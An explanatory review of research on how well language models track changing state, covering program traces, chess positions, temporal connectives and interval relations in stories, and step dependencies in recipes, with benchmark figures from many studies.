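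One explanation is that a model can often find the output without tracing the program step by step. In the example, ans is 2, 6, 12 and 20 after the first four repeats of 01. A model that notices that ans is k × (k + 1) after k repeats can multiply 501 by 502 to get 251,502. A model can also recognise a contest problem and solve it with a different method, which gives the right output but not the values of this program's variables.

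Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave the correct output for 13% of the longer runs but answered none of the 800 questions about variables correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also without reasoning, got 14.5% of the outputs and 3 of the 800 questions right. These results suggest that some outputs are easy to guess or to reach by a shortcut, perhaps because the program prints only a word or a small number.

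Asking for several values at once probably makes the question harder too. If a model got each of three values right 86% of the time, independently, it would get all three right only 64% of the time. The mid-loop question also requires stopping at exactly the right point. In the example, stopping one digit too late gives 63,252 instead of 63,250 for ans and 2 instead of 500 for cnt1. The study can't separate these effects, and it has no record of how many answers ran out of output space.

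The gap between outputs and states matters most in tasks like debugging, where a programmer needs to know a variable's value at a given line.

A small follow-up experiment suggests that finding a shortcut is only part of the difficulty. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a true fact about each of 12 hard programs, such as a formula linking one step to the next. Over three attempts at each program, this raised the number of correct outputs from 24 to only 26 out of 36. When they also asked for an explanation, the number stayed at 24. Some explanations contained the correct formula but also an arithmetic or copying error when applying it.

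The models did worst on the library routine, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about it, all of them about outputs. There were no correct answers in the other settings. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result suggests that models shouldn't be judged only on contest programs.

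### Learning from execution traces

An *execution trace* is a record of each line that a program runs and the values of its variables at that point. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, trained a 32-billion-parameter open model, the Code World Model or CWM, on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. CWM can write such a trace itself, without running the program. For a function that sets y to 1 and then runs `y += y * i` for i = 0, 1 and 2, the trace looks roughly like this:

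| Line that runs next | What changes |
|---|---|
| `y = a` | y is 1 |
| `for i in range(b)` | i is 0 |
| `y += y * i` | nothing, y is still 1 |
| `for i in range(b)` | i is 1 |
| `y += y * i` | y is 2 |
| `for i in range(b)` | i is 2 |
| `y += y * i` | y is 6 |
| `return y` | the function returns 6 |

In an experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CruxEval's output questions, which ask models to predict what code does, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The traces did not help the models fix real software bugs, where the success rate was 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them.

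The full CWM predicted 66.6% of CruxEval outputs correctly when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote out a trace, and 94.3% when it used ordinary written reasoning, which took more than twice as much text as the trace. About 97% of the states and 97% of the next lines in its CruxEval traces matched the real run exactly, though the functions in CruxEval are short.

### Losing the place in a long program

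At each step, a model that writes a trace has to choose the next line and work out the new values. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested which of these causes failures in long runs. The programs reassign five variables in a new order on each of 8 to 128 lines, which is permutation composition written as code.

CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, and GPT-5 also did worse as the programs grew. CWM's errors usually began when it wrote a line that didn't match the program. In a simplified example with three variables, a, b and c are 6, 8 and 6 after the first reassignment. The next line of the program is `a, b, c = b, a, c`, but CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`. It correctly worked out that its own line gives 6, 6 and 8, but the program's line gives 8, 6 and 6. Every later state built on this mistake.

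Rahmani then supplied the correct line at each step, so CWM only had to update the values. With this help, it got the final state right 90% of the time after 128 lines. If errors were independent, that would mean about one wrong update in 1,200. Rahmani describes this as tracking state over hundreds of steps, although the longest run tested was 128 lines.

The result depends on CWM writing out the full state each time, so that it needs only the latest state and the current line. It still has trouble finding the right line among many that look almost the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar trouble choosing among 40 similar rules in Samiei and colleagues' test. These programs run straight from top to bottom, so CWM was in effect losing track of which line it had reached. Numbering the instructions might help, but Rahmani did not test this.

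### Text values and very long traces

CWM's failures on ordinary short programs had other causes. On CruxEval, 73% of its wrong answers involved text as the output, although only 46% of the programs return text. Rahmani looked into this by nesting functions, so that each one works on the result of the one before. With numbers, lists and other data that were not text, CWM got all 70 examples right with five functions nested. With text, its accuracy fell steadily:

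| Functions nested | Accuracy on text | Prediction from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The predictions assume that CWM applies each function correctly 95.3% of the time, its average when it applied them one at a time. The actual figures are far lower, so a function's output must be harder for CWM to handle than the original text.

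Rahmani attributes these errors to the model reading tokens instead of letters. For example, CWM's vocabulary has a single token for "-.", but in the text "a-.-.b" the same characters belong to different tokens. A model that has to split the text at "-." may therefore fail to find it. This is plausible, but some functions also make the text longer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

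Traces can also exceed the output limit, since every pass through a loop adds lines. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, this affected 4.1% of the programs in HumanEval, another set of short Python problems. More compact traces would reduce the problem, but the model would then have to keep track of more of the state without writing it down.

### Skipping over part of a run

Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, tested how much of a program's run a model can skip. A debugger lets a programmer pause a program, look at its variables and then move on by one line or jump to a later one. The researchers trained a version of CWM further, and trained new models with 1.8 billion parameters, to predict the program's state after such commands.

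The models predicted single steps more accurately than jumps. On CruxEval, the new version of CWM gave the correct output 83.2% of the time when it jumped straight to the line that returns the result. The original CWM was correct 58.1% of the time when it predicted the return value in one step, and 87.7% when it wrote out a full trace. Training on jumps therefore recovered most of the benefit of writing out the trace, at least for short functions.

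Accuracy fell as the jump covered a larger share of the run, and it fell faster for the small models. The models reliably predicted which line came next, and most errors were in variable values. This seems to conflict with Rahmani's finding, but Rahmani's programs had long stretches of similar lines, and CWM wrote out every state. In ordinary functions, the lines are easy to tell apart, and a jump forces the model to work out several updates without writing them down.

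### Rebuilding a chess position from the moves

Chess moves can be written as pairs of squares, so g1f3 means the piece on g1 goes to f3. This notation doesn't name the piece. If a game includes g1f3, then f3d4, then d4c6, a reader has to trace the piece on c6 back to g1 to know that it is a knight. Each new position depends on earlier ones, much as in the cup game.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained small networks (3 to 43 million parameters) to give the exact position after every move, using 10 million games that people had played online. The networks were not language models, and they answered without written steps or tools. One type was a transformer. The other three, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, were recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from move to move.

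A chess position consists of 75 values, and a single error makes it wrong. The values cover the 64 squares, whose turn it is, and whether each side may still castle (a special move of the king and a rook). They also record whether a pawn can capture *en passant*, which is possible only immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares. The rest give the current move number and the number of half-moves (moves by one player) since the last capture or pawn move.

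At the smaller sizes, the recurrent networks did much better than the transformer. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74% of the positions in new human games right, while the others got 97 to 99%. At the largest size, all four scored at least 99.95%.

Walker and Lyons also tested the networks on games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The largest networks did worse on these, even when the games were the same length as the human ones:

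| Network | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The random games followed the same rules, and every move in them also appeared somewhere in the training data, so only the positions were unfamiliar. He and colleagues' mathematical explanation for errors in chained tasks would predict lower accuracy on these games, because training on human games covers few of the situations that random play creates. Small errors also added up over a game. The largest transformer tracked 99.6% of the human games without a mistake, but only 76.6% of the random games of the same lengths.

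### Which parts of the position go wrong

Full-length random games average about 328 half-moves, compared with 69 for the human games. The share of exactly correct positions fell as the games went on:

| Half-moves played | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100% | 99.98% |
| 80–100 | 89.8% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| 160–180 | 80.0% | 80.2% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
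| 240–260 | 72.8% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 13.2% |
| 320–340 | 37.6% | 34.5% | 46.4% | 1.3% |
| 400–420 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| 500–520 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the end, after 500 half-moves, the networks still got 93 to 97% of the individual values correct, so a typical position had two to five errors.

The errors were mainly in the pieces on the board and the two counters. Across the full-length random games, the largest networks got these parts completely right in the following shares of positions:

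| Network | All 64 squares | Turn, castling and en passant | Both counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.3% | 97.5% | 84.9% |
| SLiCE | 85.0% | 98.3% | 84.8% |
| Mamba-3 | 92.1% | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.4% | 99.9% | 65.9% |

The parts of the chess state that stayed most accurate are those that need the least history. The turn alternates, an en passant capture depends on the last move, and a side that loses the right to castle never gets it back. But the contents of a square can depend on a long chain of moves, and a counter depends on how many moves there have been. The sudden collapse in Gated DeltaNet's accuracy after about 180 half-moves seems to come mostly from the counters, since it still got the board right in 87% of all positions.

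The late failures probably also reflect the training data. Human games rarely last 400 half-moves, so the networks had seen few examples of such high move numbers. The zeros at the bottom of the table therefore don't show that the networks had lost track of the whole board.

### Chess with language models

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 language models on 3,500 chess questions without tools. In 300 of these questions, the model received a position from a real game and had to write the new position after 1 to 15 half-moves. These 300 belong to a group of 1,100 questions about the rules and the board, on which GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97%. Even if all its errors in the group had been on the tracking questions, it would have answered nearly nine in ten tracking questions correctly. The move sequences were short compared with the hundreds of moves in Walker and Lyons' random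 games, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

GPT-5 still lost track of the board on harder questions, such as finding the best move. Wen and colleagues found that it sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, and then proposed an illegal move.

Part of the difficulty is reading the position. The standard notation lists the pieces row by row and replaces runs of empty squares with a number. The row "4P3" means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares, so the reader has to count to find the pawn's square. When Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. Both are smaller models, and the researchers did not report the same test for GPT-5.

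## How models read before, after and meanwhile

Unlike program traces and lists of chess moves, recipes, manuals and stories often describe events out of order. The reader has to work out the order from connectives, verb tenses and knowledge of the world. A model that puts two steps in the wrong order will usually also get the states between them wrong, even if it tracks each change well.

### What each connective tells the reader

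*Before* and *after* can stand at the start of a sentence or in the middle, so the last two steps of the omelette recipe can take four forms:

| Sentence | Mentioned first | Happens first |
|---|---|---|
| Move the omelette to a plate before serving it. | moving | moving |
| Before serving the omelette, move it to a plate. | serving | moving |
| After moving the omelette to a plate, serve it. | moving | moving |
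| Serve the omelette after moving it to a plate. | serving | moving |

Whether the order of mention matches the order in time therefore depends on both the connective and its position. *Once* and *as soon as* behave like *after*. *Then* and *afterwards* signal that events happened in the order mentioned, and *earlier* signals the reverse.

When a text has no connective, readers normally assume that events happened in the order told, and even *and* suggests that order. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, quote the linguist Robyn Carston's example "Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth", which seems to mean that Jane brushed her teeth in bed.

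*Before* and *after* also differ in that an event introduced by *after* must have happened, while an event introduced by *before* may not have (Politzer-Ahles, Xiang and Almeida, 2017, *"Before" and "after"*). If the police defused a bomb before it exploded, there was no explosion. Similarly, in "Take the pan off the heat before the butter burns", the butter should never burn. A model that adds burnt butter to the state makes the same kind of error as one that carries out a negated action.

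*While* and *meanwhile* mean that two events overlap in time, but they don't specify which starts or ends first. *While* can also mean "although", with no reference to time, as in "While I like eggs, I rarely cook them".

### Thirteen ways for two events to relate

In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen published a precise vocabulary for such relations. It treats each event as an interval with a start and an end. Exactly one of 13 relations then holds between any two events, X and Y:

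| Relation of X to Y | What it requires | Relation of Y to X |
|---|---|---|
| before | X ends before Y starts | after |
| meets | X ends exactly when Y starts | met by |
| overlaps | X starts first and ends first, but Y starts before X ends | overlapped by |
| starts | they start together and X ends first | started by |
| during | X starts after Y and ends before Y | contains |
| finishes | X starts after Y and they end together | finished by |
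| equals | they start together and end together | equals |

*Meanwhile* is compatible with nine of Allen's thirteen interval relations, all except before, after, meets and met by. Suppose a recipe says to melt the butter and meanwhile whisk the eggs, and the butter melts from minute 0 to minute 4. The cook could whisk from minute 1 to minute 3, during the melting, or from minute 1 to minute 5, in which case the melting overlaps the whisking and the butter is ready a minute before the eggs.

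Relations can also be combined. If X is before Y and Y is before Z, then X is before Z. But if X overlaps Y and Y overlaps Z, X may be before Z, meet it or overlap it. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) worked out all 169 combinations of two relations and found that 97 leave only one possibility. In the other 72, a reader needs more information from the text to tell which relation holds.

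### Effort in human readers, habits in early models

People find events harder to process when a sentence mentions them out of chronological order. In earlier experiments, readers recalled such sentences less accurately and read them more slowly. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 20 English speakers as they read, one word at a time, sentences such as "After the scientist submitted the paper, the journal changed its policy".

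Sentences that began with *before* produced a more negative electrical signal at the front of the scalp than sentences that began with *after*. Researchers often link such signals to working memory load. The difference could arise because sentences that begin with *before* mention the later event first, or because readers are uncertain whether a *before* event happened. To separate these explanations, the researchers also put the connective in the middle of the sentence, where *after* reverses the order instead. The difference in the signal also reversed, which supports the order explanation. The evidence is modest because the statistical test for this reversal gave p = 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Readers still answered 89 to 96% of comprehension questions correctly, although only one of the questions concerned time.

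Pandia and colleagues used the same sentences to test whether models also favour telling events in chronological order. They hid the connective and compared the probabilities that eight versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, small models from 2018 to 2020, gave to *before* and *after*. A model that favours chronological order should choose *after* at the start of a sentence and *before* in the middle. The models chose *after* at the start 68 to 95% of the time, but *before* in the middle only 24 to 56% of the time. They made both choices for 20 to 41% of the sentence pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the preference was weak. The test measures the models' habits more than their understanding, because neither word is wrong in these sentences.

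A second experiment used sentences where one connective fits better than the other. Each sentence joined two events with *and*, continued with "which is to say" or "in fact", and then repeated the events with the connective hidden. *Before* fits better after "which is to say", because it restates the usual reading of *and*, while *after* fits better after "in fact", because it corrects that reading. The models preferred the better word in both versions for at most 20% of the pairs, which is below chance.

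### Festivals that never happened

A model may have learned in training that one real event came before another, and then it can order them without using the connective. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using invented events such as Wugfest and Daxday. In one example, Daxday happened once Wugfest took place, and the model has to identify which event started first. The answer is Wugfest, although the sentence mentions Daxday first.

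The benchmark's temporal part has 240 statements, each in 12 differently worded prompts, and covers 24 connectives. Half of these, such as *before*, *then* and *subsequently*, make the event in the main or first clause the earlier one. The other half, such as *after*, *once* and *as soon as*, make it the later one. Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

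Most models beat chance on these questions, but their accuracy often differed greatly between the two groups of connectives. Always picking the first event in the sentence could produce such a difference. This shortcut would get 92.5% of the questions right for the first group, because most connectives in that group can't move to the start of the sentence, but only 56.4% for the second. Across all 240 statements, it would be right about 73% of the time without any understanding of the connectives. High accuracy on the first group is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and the second group is the better test. Brubaker and colleagues didn't establish whether the models use this shortcut, which would require experiments on their internal activations.

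The larger instruction-trained Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models were more consistent across the two groups. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was also more consistent, and it beat the ordinary versions of the same model by 6 to 8 percentage points across all the kinds of connective in the benchmark. Part of this advantage may come from the test, since this model could reason before answering and the others had to answer immediately. Connectives that are more common in internet text were not easier.

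The five best models did much worse on *even though* than on other connectives in the second group. In the benchmark's answer key, Daxday is the earlier event in "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place". This is debatable, because someone could also say that a picnic went ahead even though it rained if the rain began halfway through. But the models were also at chance on questions about preferences that used *although* and similar words, so the answer key is probably not the only reason they did badly on *even though*.

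Brubaker and colleagues tested no large commercial models. They also asked only which event started first, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle events that overlap.

### Rebuilding a whole timeline

Sakhawat and colleagues gave newer models a much harder task in October 2026. They wrote 360 English passages, mostly personal stories set in Bangladesh, with a median of 241 words and 17 events. Only 22 passages mention a year or a day of the month, so a reader has to place events relative to one another. For each passage, a model received a numbered list of events and had to fill in a grid with the Allen relation between each event and every other. A passage with 17 events requires 272 entries.

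The researchers tested five models. All but Mistral Nemo, an older model from 2024, could reason before answering. The main measure is macro-F1 over the 13 relations, and a missing entry counts as an error:

| Model | Pairs answered | Correct, of all pairs | Correct, of answered pairs | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.0% | 45.2% | 75.3% | 0.270 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.1% | 35.0% | 72.8% | 0.215 |
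| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.7% | 32.8% | 56.9% | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 34.5% | 20.2% | 58.5% | 0.119 |
| Mistral Nemo | 2.4% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.003 |
| Always answering "before" | 100% | 60.7% | 60.7% | 0.058 |

No model gave as many correct answers as a program that always answers "before". Formatting errors account for much of the shortfall. If a row of the grid had too many or too few symbols, the scoring program couldn't match symbols to events, so it discarded the whole row. This happened to 18% of DeepSeek's rows and 33% of GPT-6 Luna's. More than three quarters of DeepSeek's faulty rows were off by exactly one symbol. The models seem to lose their place in a long row of similar symbols, much as they do when counting identical items.

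The researchers then wrote a more forgiving program. It aligns each faulty row from the left and from the right and keeps the entries where the two alignments agree. It also fills gaps using the model's answer for the same two events in reverse order. The new program raised the share of pairs answered from 60% to 84% for DeepSeek and from 48% to 87% for GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek's accuracy rose to about 63%, roughly what always answering "before" would score.

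Most of the shortfall in accuracy therefore came from the output format. But recovering the rows raised macro-F1 only from 0.270 to 0.301 for DeepSeek and from 0.215 to 0.243 for GPT-6 Luna, so formatting explains little of the models' difficulty with the less common relations.

Longer passages caused more unanswered pairs and more wrong answers. On passages with at most 15 events, DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini each answered at least 97% of pairs. On passages with more than 40 events, they answered 34%, 10% and 31% respectively. DeepSeek's accuracy on the pairs it answered fell from 82% to 69% over the same range. The number of events predicted the scores better than the number of words did.

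The scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models perform. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.7 Flash are small, cheap versions of their model families, and the whole experiment cost less than nine dollars. The researchers also wrote and annotated the passages and have not yet measured how often two annotators agree. The answer key is inconsistent in 32 passages, usually because it treats *meets* as transitive. If A ends when B starts and B ends when C starts, A must be before C, but the key lists A as meeting C. Leaving out these passages raised DeepSeek's macro-F1 only to 0.290 and didn't change the ranking.

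### Flashbacks and the order of a list

Stories sometimes mention events out of order. Suppose a story describes Rina's job interview in August, then adds that the company had shortlisted her in July. If the event list numbers events in the order the story mentions them, the interview is event 1 and the shortlisting is event 2, so the correct entry is that event 1 came after event 2. A model that assumes events happened in the order they were mentioned writes "before" instead.

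The passages tell 24% of their before-and-after pairs in reverse. All four of the models that produced usable grids did worse on those pairs, again with missing entries counted as wrong:

| Model | Told in order | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 25.7% | 17.5% |

When DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini gave a wrong answer about a reversed pair, the answer matched the order of mention about three quarters of the time.

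A statistical analysis that controlled for the correct answer and the distance between the events found no significant effect of reversal, but it could not have detected the effect. Every scored pair runs from an event higher on the list to one lower down, so the correct answer is "after" exactly when the list puts the later event first. Controlling for the correct answer therefore also controlled for the order of the list, which turned out to be part of the problem. Without that control, the researchers found a significant drop in accuracy for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen where the story and the list both put the later event first. GPT-6 Luna showed a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

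On the pairs the models answered, DeepSeek was right 91 to 92% of the time when at most one of the story order and the list order conflicted with the order in time, but only 74% when both did. GPT-6 Luna also did worst when both conflicted, at 71%. Gemini's accuracy fell to between 23% and 38% whenever the list put the later event first, even if the story told the events in order. Only about 4,000 of DeepSeek's 47,000 answered pairs had the story and the list in different orders, so the evidence on each order alone is weaker. But the results suggest that the order of a list in the prompt can mislead a model about time, even when nobody intends it as a timeline.

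Order of mention matters in a similar way when the events appear in pictures. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Burn After Reading*, showed models a sequence of images from a cartoon, film or photo album. The models had to say whether a sentence about the order of two events was true. The researchers tested 38 models that accept images, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 78 billion parameters. These are the average scores of the five best, where guessing gives 50%:

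| Wording | Mentioned in the order the sentence claims? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | yes | 63.8% |
| X. Then, Y | yes | 61.0% |
| Y after X | no | 59.6% |
| Y. Earlier, X | no | 56.7% |
| X. Y. (no connective) | yes | 53.6% |

The models scored about four points higher with *before* than with *after*, and with *then* than with *earlier*. The main problem is that they could hardly do the task, while people got 82.5% of such questions right. The models also tended to answer "true". When statements had no connective, they accepted most of those the benchmark counts as false, although two sentences in a row don't strictly claim any order. Asking GPT-4o to reason in writing raised its accuracy on statements about two events only from 58.3% to 60.4%, but raised it from 61.5% to 81.4% on a different task, putting shuffled sentences in the order of the pictures.

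Order of mention can also affect which event a model takes to be the cause of another, but that is a separate judgment.

### Overlap is the weak point

In the study of 360 narratives, the models did best on the most common relations. DeepSeek's F1 score was 0.65 for *before*, 0.56 for *after*, 0.42 for *contains* and 0.39 for *during*. No model scored above 0.07 for *overlaps* or *overlapped by*, though the exact scores are uncertain because these two relations make up only 2.5% of the pairs.

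The errors on overlapping events were usually near misses. An Allen relation depends on four comparisons, each between the start or end of one event and the start or end of the other. In 84% of DeepSeek's wrong answers about overlaps, only one of the four was wrong. For example, a model that labels an overlap "before" is wrong only about whether the first event had ended when the second began. Across all relations, the models got this comparison wrong most often.

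Stories rarely state when an event ends, so part of the difficulty may lie in the text. Results from a test that gives end dates fit this explanation. In *ChronoSense*, Islakoglu and Kalo (2025) gave models the start and end years of two real events and asked whether a particular Allen relation held between them. For example, the fourth cholera pandemic (1863 to 1875) was before the Second World War (1939 to 1945). Without worked examples, GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions about *overlaps* correctly, close to its average of 87% for all 13 relations. It did worst on *equals*, at 69%.

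The two tests are not directly comparable, because a true-or-false question, where guessing scores 50%, is easier than choosing one of 13 labels. Still, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could apply the definition of an overlap when it had the dates. The six other models in the study were smaller. Several scored close to 50%, and others often gave no clear answer.

Some of GPT-4o's success may have come from already knowing about the events. When Islakoglu and Kalo replaced the events' names with "Event A" and "Event B" but kept the years, the model's average score fell from 87% to 78%. Adding three worked examples raised the average to 95%, so the model may also have misinterpreted some of the questions without them. Asking it to think step by step lowered the average to 65%. The researchers limited answers to 512 tokens in that setting, so some of the drop may come from answers that were cut off before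 they reached a conclusion.

Dates may also explain why models did better on legal documents than on stories. *LEXTIME* (Barale, Barrett et al., 2025) tests models on 512 questions about the order of events in US federal complaints over labour disputes and 512 about short stories. GPT-4o did up to 10.5 percentage points better on the complaints, which contain about 11 times as many dates. With three worked examples, it got 77.4% of the legal questions right. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score for any group of questions, 80.8%, on pairs in which the text states one event and only implies the other.

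Written reasoning did not reliably help here either. On average, the four strongest models got 75.1% of the legal questions right with three worked examples and 71.5% when the examples also spelled out the reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception when it had only one example, as reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.1% to 77.6%. Events in subordinate clauses were much more common among the errors than in the dataset as a whole, which suggests that sentence structure still caused trouble when the dates were clear. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

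### Answers that contradict each other

*Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models hold a consistent timeline. It asks each question about a passage twice, once with *before* and once with *after*, so that exactly one of the two correct answers is "yes". The test has 224 such pairs.

| Model, with worked examples | Both answers right | Same answer to both questions |
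|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 46.4% | 49.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.9% | 85.1% |

GPT-4 gave opposite answers that were both wrong in only about 5% of the pairs. Nearly all its failures were therefore contradictions, which a user who asked only one of the two questions would not have noticed. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer to almost everything. These models are now several generations old, but Sakhawat and colleagues cite two later studies (Kim and Hwang, 2025; Yang and colleagues, 2026) in which models still changed their answers when the same question about order was worded differently.

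The 2026 grids allow a similar check because each pair of events appears twice, once in each direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash contradicted itself in 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both directions, GPT-6 Luna in 6.4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 21.3% and Qwen3.7 Flash in 37.6%. This is an easier test of consistency than asking separate questions, because a model filling in the second half of the grid can look back at the first.

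A consistent timeline can still be wrong. DeepSeek's answers rarely contradicted each other, but a quarter of them disagreed with the answer key. The researchers also used a program to convert each model's answers into the closest timeline without contradictions. For DeepSeek, this raised the share of all pairs answered correctly from 45% to 59%, mostly by filling in missing entries. Simply filling every missing entry with "before" instead raised it to 70%.

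### Chains of relations

If an interview came before a job offer and the offer came before a move, then the interview came before the move. In the narratives, an average of 89% of the relations in a passage follow from two others in this way. Sakhawat and colleagues therefore checked whether the models had failed to infer such relations from ones they had already worked out.

For pairs of events at least two sentences apart, DeepSeek had the two relations needed to infer the correct answer right in only 4.4% of its errors. When it got a relation right, two correct relations that implied it were available 78% of the time. Its errors were concentrated around particular events that it had misplaced, which suggests that it had trouble reading the relations from the text in the first place.

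Combining relations can be hard too, especially for models that can't write out their reasoning. *EventHopNLI* (Mathai and Pierrehumbert, 2025) removes nearly all the difficulty of reading by describing 4 to 32 fictional battles in plain statements, such as that the end of battle A was before the start of battle B. If B and C started at the same time, it takes two steps to conclude that A was before C. The model has to say whether a claim about two battles is true, false or undefined.

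GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of only 0.36 and Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.40, compared with 0.32 for random answers. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, reached 0.76 after training on about 14,000 examples. The models without this training may have misunderstood the labels, because "false" also covers claims that the text leaves open and "undefined" applies only when the text contradicts itself. GPT-4o rarely chose "undefined". Mathai and Pierrehumbert did not ask for written reasoning, and they left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because its results varied drastically between runs. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models.

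Statements that two things happened at the same time made the task much harder for RoBERTa. In a version without them, where every statement used *before*, its macro-F1 was 0.95. Mathai and Pierrehumbert attribute this to the search a solver has to do. To tell whether A came before B, a solver can normally ignore everything earlier than A. But if C happened at the same time as A, everything connected to C might also matter. RoBERTa also did better when the statements followed the order of the events, possibly because this leaves fewer ways to describe the same timeline.

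### Little direct evidence on meanwhile

EventHopNLI comes closest to a direct test of simultaneity, but its "simultaneous" statements concern single moments, such as the start of one battle and the end of another, while *meanwhile* and *while* usually connect events that last for some time. WUGNECTIVES includes *while* only in the sense of "although". Song and colleagues filtered their image sequences to avoid overlapping events. LEXTIME groups eight Allen relations together as "simultaneous", so its questions can't distinguish an overlap from an event that takes place entirely during another. Its narratives contain words like *while*, but it scores answers by relation, not by connective.

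Allen relations are also an awkward test of *meanwhile*, because the word is compatible with several of them. Models in the narrative study were prompted to choose the most plausible relation when the passage did not state one. For "Melt butter in a pan. Meanwhile, whisk eggs in a bowl", a model would have to choose one of nine possible relations, and it could be marked wrong even though it understood the text.

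Questions about what the text settles would be fairer. A model could be asked whether the melting and the whisking overlapped (they did) and whether all the butter had melted when the cook started whisking (it hadn't, or the steps would not have overlapped). It could also be asked whether the whisking finished before the butter had melted. The recipe doesn't specify this, so a model that answered "yes" would be adding an order that the writer left out. Whether the cook could do the two steps one after the other instead is a separate question that depends on what each step needs.

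## Which step depends on which in recipes, how-to guides and lab protocols

Readers of most procedures have to work out for themselves which steps need the results of others. A model can make a cook wait for no reason by inferring a dependency that doesn't exist, or drop a step that the rest of an experiment relies on because it misses one.

### Reading dependencies from a recipe graph

In a recipe graph, a dependence can run through several other steps. This simplified graph is for a shortcake recipe that Lal and colleagues use as an example:

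```
mix flour --> divide dough --> put on tray --> bake --> cool --+

+--> assemble
mix strawberries and sugar ------------------------------------+
```

Cooling the shortcakes depends on mixing the flour, although three other steps lie between them. A graph like this can answer several kinds of question:

- A precondition question starts from a later step and concerns what it needs. The shortcakes can't cool unless someone has put the dough on a tray and baked it.
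- An effect question starts from an earlier step and concerns what its result is for. Mixing the flour matters to every later step that handles the dough.
- An independence question concerns two steps with no path between them, such as baking the dough and mixing the strawberries with sugar.

A reader can prove that one step depends on another by finding a single path of dependencies between them. Proving that two steps are independent is harder, because the reader has to rule out every path, and recipe writers almost never mention that steps are independent.

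Lal and colleagues took 57 recipes with graphs and wrote two questions for each pair of steps, such as "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?" and "Must Step 10 happen after Step 8?". The two always have the same answer. The main set has 2,840 questions, split evenly between dependent and independent pairs. The researchers left out some independent pairs to get this balance, so these must have outnumbered the dependent ones. Cooks therefore have a lot of freedom to rearrange the steps in ordinary recipes.

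### The bias towards seeing a dependence

When GPT-4o answered without explaining itself, it called nearly every pair dependent. Other ways of prompting helped, but the bias remained in all the models in this table, which date from 2024:

| Model and prompt | Dependent pairs recognised | Independent pairs recognised | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 92% | 19% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before the answer | 98% | 32% | 0.60 |
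| GPT-4o, explanation after the answer | 86% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explanation after the answer | 97% | 44% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, explanation after the answer | 93% | 54% | 0.73 |

Explaining afterwards worked better than reasoning first, even though an explanation can't change an answer that the model has already written. The gain probably comes from the wording of the prompt, which in the published examples reads "Explain why or why not Step 10 must happen after Step 2". This makes "no" a more natural reply than a plain yes-or-no question does. The explanations were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. People gave GPT-4o's explanations an average of 3.8 out of 5, but the average fell to 2.9 when the researchers scored every explanation of a wrong answer as zero.

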